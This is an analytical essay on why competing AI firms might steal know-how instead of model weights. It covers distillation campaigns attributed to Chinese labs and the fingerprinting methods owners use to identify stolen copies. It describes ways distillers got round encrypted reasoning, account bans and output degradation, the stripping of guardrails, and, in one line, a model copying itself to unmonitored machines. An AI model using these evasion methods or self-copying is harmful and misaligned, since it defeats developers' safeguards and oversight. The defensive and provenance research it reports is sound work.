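# Why rival firms would target AI know-how rather than stealing model weights

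## What is the argument, and what could a rival steal?

A company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, has two sorts of secret that a thief might want. One is the weights, the enormous file of numbers that makes up each trained model. The other is know-how, which covers everything that helps a firm build models but is not a finished model. Much of the writing on AI security concerns the theft of weights, usually by foreign governments, criminals or terrorists. But if a competing company sold a service that ran on a stolen model, the owner might recognise the model and sue, and prosecutors might bring charges. According to the argument, a competitor therefore gains little from the weights, and if it steals anything it will target recipes, data practices, plans and people.

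### How training produces a file

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, lists compute, data and algorithms as the main inputs to a modern AI system. Compute is processing power. Data, for a language model, is mostly text. Algorithms are the methods that use the compute and data, including the architecture, which is the model's structure before training begins.

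Engineers start with an architecture that has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. The training program feeds the model a passage of text, and the model predicts the next fragment of a word. The program measures the error and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the numbers encode a great deal about language and the world. Later stages, called post-training, adjust the same numbers so that the model follows instructions and works through problems. The final values are the weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

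A model's weights are stored as a large file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, in line with the "few terabytes" Brundage gives for a model of that size in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Producing the file is the expensive part. An earlier RAND report on protecting weights (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

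Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find know-how in code on developers' hard drives, in documentation and collaboration tools, in messages, and in the memories of researchers, executives and many other staff. The same procedure often exists in several of these forms, so a thief can copy the code, take the document or get a developer to talk. A custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while a useful tuning trick may fit into a few sentences. One theme the RAND team identified in its expert workshop discussions was that insights are ideas, which a person might pass on in a 30-minute call. The team included under this theme the importance of knowing what does not work. Such negative results are easy to overlook as a target because they are not visible in a finished product.

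### The targets

A rival that had copied the file containing GPT-4's weights in 2023 could have run the model on its own machines without paying OpenAI or keeping to its terms. A rival without the weights can still attempt distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The law firm Beck Reed Riden notes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that access to the model's answers is enough for this.

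A recipe is the full procedure for training a model. It covers the architecture, the data mixture, the settings, the order of the stages and the environments for reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary company, FrontierOrg, whose training team has found a combination of techniques that reaches a given level of capability with far less compute than competitors use. Dr. Chen, a researcher on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the make-up of the data. A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who gets into any one of those accounts, or the laptop, can now steal a recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved compute. That figure is hypothetical,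 but this kind of carelessness is common.

Data practices are how a developer collects, cleans, mixes and generates training data. A published example is the filtering of C4, a large text corpus, where decisions about what to keep materially affected the performance of models trained on it.

Roadmaps are a firm's plans for research and products. Brundage lists product plans among the things an AI company has to protect, along with code, customer data and algorithmic insights. For example, a firm that knew the launch date and price of a competitor's next coding model could release its own model earlier or cut its price first.

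Employees are a target because they know nearly everything a rival could steal except the weights. RAND's 2024 report contrasts the weights with the architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building. Brundage adds that staff move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them. Hiring a competitor's researcher is ordinarily lawful, but the law forbids misappropriation, which is the wrongful acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Several recent disputes concern the line between hiring and misappropriation. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes allegations that employees took model-related secrets in their last days at work, concealed it and went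 straight to a competitor.

RAND's own term, algorithmic insight, covers only part of this ground. It means a technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems, and it leaves out weights, raw datasets and anything already public. A roadmap is therefore know-how but not an algorithmic insight, and so is a privately assembled dataset, although a new method of cleaning that dataset would qualify. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort the insights by the point at which they enter a model's life:

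- Training insights change what developers train or how they train it. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is one. So are scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and its compute, and so help a developer to budget a training run.
- Post-training insights improve a model after the main training run, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the sort they prefer.
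- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use. Quantisation, for instance, stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory.

The boundaries between RAND's categories are loose. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps before it answers, is under inference in RAND's definition but under post-training in its appendix. The named examples are all public now, so a thief would no longer need to steal them, but they illustrate the kind of know-how a developer might keep secret.

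### The rival among RAND's attackers

The argument applies to legitimate competitors, meaning firms that sell AI openly and have customers, investors and assets that a court or government can reach. "Legitimate" here describes only the firm's business, since the firm may well be considering theft. The definition excludes criminal gangs and intelligence services.

Security planners usually start with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which attackers the defences must stop. To classify what attackers can do, RAND's 2024 report introduced five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and the 2026 report keeps them unchanged.

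| Class | People | Time | Budget | Whose operations it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial espionage organisations |
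| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The scheme does not name competing AI firms. The nearest entry is industrial espionage organisations, in OC3. The classes rank single operations, not the wealth of whoever orders them, so OC3's budget can fit even a company that spends billions on data centres. Money is also only part of the step up to OC4, whose attackers can draw on state resources that an ordinary company lacks, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. A company can hire ten good professionals or win over one person who already works at the target, and OC3 covers both. RAND put outside hackers and insiders in one class because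 a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures overlap only in part.

### The argument, step by step

No single published work seems to state the whole argument for competing firms. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. A stolen copy of a model earns a rival little unless the rival deploys it, that is, sells access to it or builds it into a product.
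2. Open deployment exposes the copy to identification by its owner.
3. Identification brings penalties that would ruin a legitimate competitor, or at least cost it more than it gained.
4. Stolen know-how gives more lasting value, with less exposure.
5. Therefore a rational legitimate competitor that steals at all seeks know-how and leaves the weights alone.

Let *U* be the value of stolen weights to a rival that runs the model only internally, and let *D* be their value if the rival also sells a service based on them. If it sells openly, it has a probability *p* of being identified and penalized, with a loss of *L*. Know-how is worth *K*, with a probability *q* of exposure and a resulting loss of *M*. The rival does better with know-how if *K* − *qM* is greater than both *U* and *D* − *pL*. In these terms, premise 1 is that *U* is small, premises 2 and 3 together are that *pL* is large, and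 premise 4 is that *K* is large and *qM* is small.

The argument depends on Premise 1 more than it appears to. If *U* is large, the rival can use the stolen model only internally, so the owner's chance of recognising a product doesn't matter. Premises 2 and 3 support the conclusion only together, because a ruinous penalty doesn't deter a firm that is sure of escaping it. The conclusion only ranks targets and gives no reason to think that any particular firm steals. A firm that can hire, read published papers or query a competitor's model may find that no theft is worth the risk. The notation also leaves out the chance that the owner notices the theft while it is happening. This omission probably makes weights look like a better target than they are, since RAND's 2024 report expects the size of the file to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor.

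Premise 2 is a factual claim, because researchers can test whether an owner can recognise a copy by its fingerprint, a natural or planted feature of the model. White-box tests need the suspect model's weights, while black-box tests need only its answers, which are usually all an owner has at first. Premise 3 is partly about facts and partly about incentives. Court orders are on record, but a penalty deters only managers who expect to face it, and those at a firm in a permissive jurisdiction, a country where the owner could not expect an effective judgment, may not. Premises 1 and 4 are mainly about incentives, because the value of a model or a recipe depends on what the thief already has. A recipe is of little use to a firm that lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry it out.

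Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he calls hastily written, comes closest to stating the premises in one place, though it is mostly about states. He expects little profit from serving a stolen model to the public and few research insights from weights alone, and he adds that an owner could train in a secret trigger phrase and later use it to recognise a copy. He expects poor profits because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's costs and undercut it, but a large competitor with its own data centres could have both. The case against such a competitor selling a stolen model therefore has to rest on identification and penalties, so premises 2 and 3 matter far more here than for Banerjee's states. He also names an important exception to premise 1, a model not yet released that could speed up the thief's own research. RAND's 2026 report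 separately supports premise 4, rating certain insights as in some respects more valuable than any single model. Leopold Aschenbrenner had reached a similar judgment in 2024 in *lock down the labs*, an essay about Chinese espionage in Situational Awareness. He argued that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would not do much for China, though he expected weights to matter greatly once models could automate AI research.

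But weights embody every costly input at once. *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the lead author of RAND's report on weights, is an early statement of that view. Nevo argues that a thief who takes the weights skips the compute, the data and the algorithmic work, saving at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and can then run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief still needs some machine-learning skill and perhaps details of the architecture, which Nevo calls "fairly small potatoes". When Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models would soon make the stolen weights obsolete, Nevo conceded that this mattered for competition between countries but thought a theft might still give the attacker years of advantage. A competitor would save as much as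 any other thief, so on this view it has every reason to want the weights. However, Nevo was most worried about people who would use a model to do something terrible, and they don't need to sell anything. He therefore didn't need to establish whether a competitor could earn income from stolen weights without revealing the theft.

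## What would a rival gain from stolen weights that it could not get by querying the model?

A company that wants the abilities of a competitor's model can try to steal the weights, or it can open accounts and query the model. Querying requires no break-in, and it may provide most of what the company wants if access to the model is sold publicly. Stealing the weights is worth the extra risk only if they add enough to what querying provides.

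### What a copy would earn

A firm that stole a leading model's weights could sell access to the model under its own name without paying for the training run or accepting the conditions that come with an account. Some of those conditions are aimed at competitors. OpenAI's services agreement generally forbids customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it does not sell access in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Providers also watch for abuse and close accounts, but Nevo told Rodriguez that such monitoring no longer matters once a thief runs the model independently. The thief can also train away the guardrails, the refusals and other restraints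 that the developer built in.

A firm with paying customers and a reputation would gain little from running a stolen model without guardrails, because it would have to restore most of them before a bank or a hospital would buy the service. It would gain more from having no usage limits, though mainly for internal research, which brings in no sales.

Avoiding the training cost also gives the rival less of a price advantage than one might expect, because the owner has already spent that money. In a price war, both can cut prices to the cost of running the model, and that cost will probably be lower for the owner, which has more customers to keep its machines busy. Even if the stolen model were not yet on sale to the public, Banerjee assumes that the owner would release its best model and win on economies of scale. A large competitor could come close to the same scale, but it would have to run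 the stolen model on chips that it could otherwise use for its own.

A rival would need many chips to run the stolen model. Holding one copy of a two-terabyte model would take at least 15 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. The rival would also need software that runs the model correctly and fast enough to sell, which the weight file does not include.

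Customers can already buy the original from its owner, with support and regular updates, except in countries where the owner does not sell. Even there, a thief would have competition. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) shows this for China, where grey-market sellers register accounts in bulk, get round identity checks and send customers' requests through proxies called transfer stations, which hide where the requests come from. Some customers pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. The sellers can afford this because they collect free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several people and sell logs of customers' requests and the responses. Some also cheat customers by passing their requests to a cheaper model. A firm selling a stolen copy of Claude in China would therefore compete with heavily discounted access to Claude.

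The stolen copy would also lack any improvements the owner made after the theft. The rival could train it further, but without the training recipe that the owner will use for the next version.

Banerjee's list of possible motives contains little else for such a firm. Several of the motives are not commercial. A thief might strip out the guardrails to use the model for mass surveillance or bioterrorism, or publish the weights out of a belief that models should be open. The model might even copy itself to machines that its developer does not monitor. Selling the weights to a government could make money, and Banerjee thinks some governments might pay $100 million or more. But he doubts that the weights are worth so much, partly because freely available models may be only a couple of months behind. He also lists profit from a public service and insight into research methods, but he expects little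 of either, so one reader objected that these were really reasons not to steal.

### How fast the lead runs out

In figures published in 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, the median leading model stayed at the top of Epoch's capability index for about seven weeks. The index combines many tests into a single score. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, were about four months, or roughly 17 weeks, behind the best. For a rough calculation, assume that a thief needs eight weeks to adapt the software, test the service, disguise where the model came from and put the copy on sale.

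| When the thief copies the model | Week of sale, counted from the model's release | Position against the best model | Lead over open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release day | 8 | Overtaken 1 week earlier | 9 weeks |
| 4 weeks after release | 12 | Overtaken 5 weeks earlier | 5 weeks |
| 9 weeks after release | 17 | Overtaken 10 weeks earlier | None |

A stolen copy typically never leads the market, and a thief who is slow to get in ends up selling a model no better than those customers can download for free.

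A rival's gain also depends on how good its own models are. If the rival trails the owner by *g* weeks, steals the model *a* weeks after release, and takes *t* weeks to put the copy on sale, the copy will be better than what the rival could have offered anyway for about min(*g*, 17) − *a* − *t* weeks. When *t* is eight, a rival that trails by six weeks gains nothing even if it steals the model on release day, because its own next model is ready before the copy goes on sale. A rival half a year behind gains nine weeks from the same theft. Firms well behind the frontier therefore have the most to gain, but they would also find a sudden jump in quality hardest to explain.

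These figures are averages, and half of leading models stay in first place longer than the median. A model that has lost first place can still sell well, and an open-weight model with the same score may be worse at the work customers care about. Nine weeks of sales could also easily cover the cost of a theft in RAND's OC3 class, whose budget is at most $1 million. Decay therefore makes *D*, the value of a copy that the rival sells openly, much smaller than the cost of training would suggest, but not close to zero. Nevo's suggestion that a country could gain years of advantage is hard to apply to a company that can download a comparable model four months later.

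### What a weight file reveals

A rival might want the weights to study rather than to sell. The file contains tensors, which are large arrays of numbers. One participant in *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a forum discussion of an imaginary unreleased model, noted that a thief would at least get a list of the tensors with their sizes, and probably with informative names. An engineer could infer much of the architecture from this list. If the first tensor measures 128,000 by 8,192 and the same group of tensors then repeats 80 times, the engineer will guess that the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, represents each token by 8,192 numbers and has 80 layers.

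Some details can't be read from the sizes, such as the activation function, a simple formula that a layer applies to the numbers passing through it. The same participant suggested trying the standard formulas and keeping the one that gives the best test results. Another participant was less hopeful, guessing that reconstruction from named tensors alone could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the architecture contained. That range is too wide to be much of an estimate, but the participant had in mind the real case of Google's Gemma model. Engineers needed considerable effort to get it working properly, even with a paper that described it and a (faulty) implementation to start from.

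Language models also memorise some of the passages they train on, and clever prompting can recover a few of these word for word. Having the weights makes the passages easier to find, but querying the model is often enough. Banerjee mentions another approach, model inversion, which is a family of attacks that work backwards from a model to its training data. Both methods yield only samples of that data. The data mixture, meaning how much of each kind of text the developer used and in what order, is much harder to recover, because training adds trillions of small adjustments together in the same set of numbers.

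Other parts of the know-how were never in the weights file. Failed experiments produced other models, which the developer probably deleted. Reinforcement-learning environments consist of tasks, simulated workplaces and scoring programs that ran outside the model during training, so they affected the weights but are not stored in them. The schedule of training settings is not stored there either.

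Banerjee allows for one exception. If a company trained a model on its internal documents, a thief could learn the company's methods by asking the model about them. A reader of his post doubted that current models were trained on such documents. Developers do have some reason to include them, since a model that helps staff with research is more useful if it knows how the company works. Models for internal use are therefore more likely to have been trained on them.

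Banerjee also says that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets already, and two people in the forum discussion expected such a thief to get at least part of the code. This weakens the contrast between weights and know-how as targets, because a rival might get both in one break-in. The rival would still have to decide whether to take terabytes of weights in addition to code and documents that might fit on a memory stick.

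### How distillation works

A rival can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) contrasts this with older industrial espionage, in which a thief had to break into a company's network to reach its trade secrets. When a company offers its model as a service, anyone who can send requests to the model through its API can try to clone some of its abilities.

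A firm whose own model is poor at repairing faulty code could prepare 50,000 prompts, each containing a broken program and a request to repair it. It could send them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and store the answers. It could then run each repaired program, discard those that still fail, and train its own model, the student, on the rest as worked examples.

This training resembles the prediction training that produced the student, except that the text now comes from the teacher. For each token in an answer, the training program looks up the probability *p* that the student assigned to the token the teacher wrote and records a penalty of −ln *p*. The penalty is about 2.3 if that probability was 10 percent and about 0.2 if it was 80 percent. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over all the answers, and the student comes to write repairs much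 as the teacher does.

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic calls the method legitimate but objects to competitors using it covertly and against its terms. It also describes uses beyond copying answers. Some of the prompts it traced to the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in its own reinforcement learning. Other distillers have a model invent the tens of thousands of tasks that reinforcement learning requires. Querying can therefore help a rival build reinforcement learning environments, which a weight file does not contain.

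A distiller can also switch to a new model once it is released, while a firm that stole the old model's weights would have to steal the new ones too. Anthropic released a new model while another Chinese company, MiniMax, was running a distillation campaign. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Collecting a model's answers costs little by the industry's standards. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported ran to 151 million exchanges. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), citing Fortune, puts the price of output from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, at $50 per million tokens. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, the campaign's output would total 302 billion tokens and cost about $15 million, or between $1.5 million and $4.5 million at the grey market's discounts. This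 estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because the length of the answers is a guess, the charge for input is left out, and the campaign used Opus models rather than Fable. Even so, the full price is well below the $78 million that RAND cited as the cost of training GPT-4. The distiller must still have a capable model of its own to train, a large expense that a thief of weights avoids.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported in 2026

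Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made accusations in February. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, were behind more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee. It had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to a Reuters report in The News, and had found "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model write out its full reasoning. It named no company and said that such attempts came from researchers and private firms worldwide.

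In June Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models. Three months later it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers distillation, hacking, fraud and other abuses of Claude. This time it accused seven Chinese laboratories, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about attempts in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked the core of that activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI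 spearheaded a campaign*.

| Accuser and month | Accused | Volume | Accounts or users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | No company named | Over 100,000 prompts | – | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Part of about 24,000 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Hundreds | Anthropic |
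| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Part of about 24,000 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, 22 April to 5 June | Over 25,000 | Uren |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | Over 3,500 | The Straits Times |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Infobae |
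| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges, 14 days in July | – | Infobae |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million exchanges, June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation | Infobae |
| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot, at the core | 16,000 extraction requests, July | Over 4,000 | Tom's Hardware |

The rows can't be added up to a total because Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba overlap in time. The smaller number of accounts in September seems to cover only those that shared one fixed instruction, which made Claude set out its reasoning before it answered. The counts of exchanges also measure effort rather than success. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the records to train three generations of Qwen, but nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much worse Qwen would have been without them.

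Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly came close to selling a stolen model just by querying Claude. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, nearly 300,000 in ten days, and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with requests that reached it through outside tools, and Anthropic claims both companies kept the answers as training data. If so, they were supplying a competitor's model to their customers and distilling it at the same time, without needing the weights for either purpose. Alibaba is said to have used Claude as a research assistant on its training infrastructure and on new architectures.

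It is fair to question these accusations, because they come from competitors of the accused. Anthropic also cites the campaigns in support of export controls on chips, a policy it already favoured. It described the evidence for its February claims in general terms: internet addresses, shared payment methods, and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Some of its industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI offered less evidence. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that it gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot and was unsure whether all the operators it saw were a single actor. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. In October The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek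 had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Neither firm had confirmed this when IBTimes UK covered the story, and no one had published server logs or training data that would settle it.

The US government backs the general charge. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models. Exame names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies said DeepSeek had started by late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

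The accused companies sell AI openly, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so they are legitimate competitors for the purposes of this argument. Their reported conduct fits the prediction that such firms would rather query a model than steal its weights. But it is weak evidence, because a provider sees every request that reaches its service and may never notice a competent intruder. Providers will therefore notice far more distillation than theft, whatever rivals prefer.

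### Where querying falls short

The most sought-after material is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Providers hide it because a student model trained on the full reasoning learns how the teacher reached the result as well as the result itself. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software as a block, which the software returns with the next request. The operators in July worked around the encryption rather than breaking it. Tom's Hardware explains that one of their methods was to take a block from one conversation and ask a model in another to decode it. Independent researchers had found a related weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When they gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. The same attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the report.

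Someone who holds the weights can read the model's reasoning, because it is ordinary output on their own machines. They can also see the probability the model gave to every possible next token, whereas a service usually returns only the chosen words, and they can run as many queries as their hardware allows. A stolen copy would therefore be more useful than an API for training the rival's own model. The rival could benefit from this privately, without selling anything, which counts against premise 1.

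Account bans are a second obstacle, and they may be a growing one. In February Anthropic described proxy networks that replaced each banned account with a new one, including a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim by October that new defences had cut distillation by 90 to 99 percent, with bans sometimes following within two hours. Those figures are Anthropic's own, and it conceded that it had yet to see a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new measures. It also expected a permanent contest with those trying to evade them. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said that the restrictions had only pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI.

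Providers can make their models' answers less useful for training, as well as refuse to answer. Google says it has defences that degrade the performance of a student model trained on Gemini's outputs, and the US agencies found distillers checking whether a provider had altered its model's behaviour for this purpose. Zhipu seems to have encountered a similar defence. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards were degrading its attacks, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another company.

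A model trained on another model's answers usually trails the original, even when the answers are good. It learns from the questions that someone thought to ask, so skill in repairing code may not carry over to drafting contracts. It also starts late, since nobody can query a model before its release. In an April memo reported by ASIS International, White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign firms release products that appear to match the originals "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. A distilled model can still be strong. A US government centre rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model most capable of hacking to date, and Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled American models while developing it. It is unknown how much of that ability came from distillation.

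A rival cannot query a model that its developer has not released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that these internal models are the more valuable target for China, since they may be better than anything on sale. A competitor would want them for the same reason, and could get their abilities only by breaking in or persuading an insider to help.

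## Could the owner show that a rival's model is a stolen copy?

Premise 2 is that selling a stolen model openly exposes the theft. How much it does depends on what the owner can examine. If the rival publishes the weights, the owner can run white-box tests on them. If the rival sells only the model's answers, the owner has to start with black-box tests, which are less reliable and easier to evade. The owner can't test a copy that the rival never deploys.

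### Comparing two sets of weights

An untrained model's weights are random numbers. Two developers will practically never draw the same ones, and traces of them remain after training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that trained models still matched their own random starts, and that models with different starts did not come to match even when they trained on the same data in the same order. A close match between two sets of weights therefore points to both having come from the same original model, not just from similar training text.

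An owner could recognise an unaltered copy by comparing the weights position by position. But the same model can be stored as many different files. Each layer contains thousands of units, each of which combines some numbers and passes on a result. Suppose unit A multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 5 and its result by 3, while unit B uses 1, 4 and 7. If someone swaps the two units along with their weights, the layer computes exactly what it did before, but all six numbers have moved.

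Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this property. They shuffle the units of the owner's model 99 times and measure how closely the original and each shuffled version resemble the suspect. If the models have separate origins, the original order is no more likely than any other to match the suspect, so the unshuffled version has a one in 100 chance of being closest. If the suspect descends from the owner's model and nobody has reordered its units, the unshuffled version should be closest. A faster variant pairs each unit with its most similar counterpart in the other model and checks whether the pairs fall in the same order. They tried the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than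 a third of the number used to train the original.

These tests fail if the thief has reordered the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another, which uses two sets of weights that act on the same units. It matches the units of one model to those of the other, first using one set of weights and then using the other set. The two matchings agree if the models are related, whatever order their units are in, and disagree if they are not. The test lacks the mathematical guarantee of the simpler ones, but it separated every related pair of models from the 141 unrelated pairs. It also did not falsely match two models that the team had trained on the same data from different random starts.

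Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the tables in which each model stores a row of numbers for every token it knows. Their method finds the reordering of the columns that best lines up the two tables and gives the result a score *c*, which equals the number of columns *n* if the match is perfect. They estimate the chance of so good a match between unrelated models as roughly

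*n*! × e^(−*c*²/2).

The factor *n*!, the number of possible reorderings, corrects for having picked the best one. In one experiment, researchers gave a small Qwen model with 896 columns a different vocabulary, discarded its old table and trained it on 12 billion tokens. The score was only 326 out of 896, but the formula still gives a chance of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰. After the first 1.6 billion tokens, the test had found nothing because the new table was still too crude.

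A number that small rules out coincidence, provided the assumptions behind it hold. It does not show which model came first or whether the copying was lawful. Two firms' models would also match if both had started from the same free model, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method cannot yet determine how related models descend from one another. An owner who trained from scratch and kept dated intermediate copies could use them to show that its model came first and was not built on another.

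Other white-box methods reduce each model to a short summary, such as the spread of the weights in each layer, and compare the summaries. Their quality varies a good deal. Zhang and Goldstein ran five methods on a common benchmark, allowing each to flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs by mistake. Their own method found 100 percent of the related pairs, and the other four found 99, 94, 63 and 37 percent.

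The better summaries survive ordinary changes to a model. In *SELF* (2025), storing Llama 2 at lower precision moved its fingerprint by less than 0.02 on the method's scale. Heavy additional training on computer code moved Qwen's fingerprint by about 21, which still left it closer to the original than any unrelated model was. Zhang and Goldstein also corrupted the token tables of two models. The models soon did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam, but the alignment score stayed above 99 percent of its maximum. They warn, however, that some ways of disguising the weights might escape their current method.

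### Recognising a model by its answers

If the rival's service sells only answers, the owner can test it with a trigger, such as the secret passphrase that Banerjee suggested. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, in which the owner keeps a secret list of prompts, each with an expected response, sends the prompts to the suspect service and counts the matches. Some owners train the model on these pairs. Others search the finished model for prompts that already produce a response that no other model gives. A good trigger does not worsen the model's ordinary performance, still works after further training, and does not look like a test to the firm running the service.

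An owner can plant a fingerprint in a model with little loss of quality. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), researchers spread an owner's signature over the answers to many natural-looking questions, and average accuracy on standard tests fell by at most 0.02. But the owner has to plant the fingerprint before the theft, because a thief who takes an earlier version of the weights gets a model without it.

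Statistical tests need no planting, so an owner can also apply them to a model that left the building unmarked. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out one that checks whether the suspect's answers are closer to those of its supposed parent than to those of unrelated models. If the suspect continues a set of prompts in the same way as the parent 60 percent of the time, that means little by itself. It means much more if the best of 50 unrelated models agrees with the parent only 35 percent of the time. (These percentages are invented for illustration.)

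The choice of questions matters too. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes ErrorTrace, a method that looks at mistakes on the grounds that recurrent errors often identify a model better than correct answers do. Most good models can name the capital of Australia, so a shared correct answer to that question is little evidence of copying. In *Stemma* (2026), the tester builds the fingerprint using the original model's probabilities for each next token. Only the owner of a closed model can see all of those, which gives the owner an advantage over an outside investigator in choosing questions.

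### Ten secret prompts

Suppose an owner has planted ten secret prompts, each with an odd answer that an unrelated model would give one time in 100. The owner sends all ten to a rival's service and gets at least eight of the odd answers back. If the prompts are independent, the chance that an unrelated model would do this is

Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 8, 9 and 10.

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* prompts match. There are 45 ways to choose eight, so the first term is 45 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 0.98, or about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The other two terms hardly change the total. An owner could test every AI service in the world with these prompts and not expect a false match.

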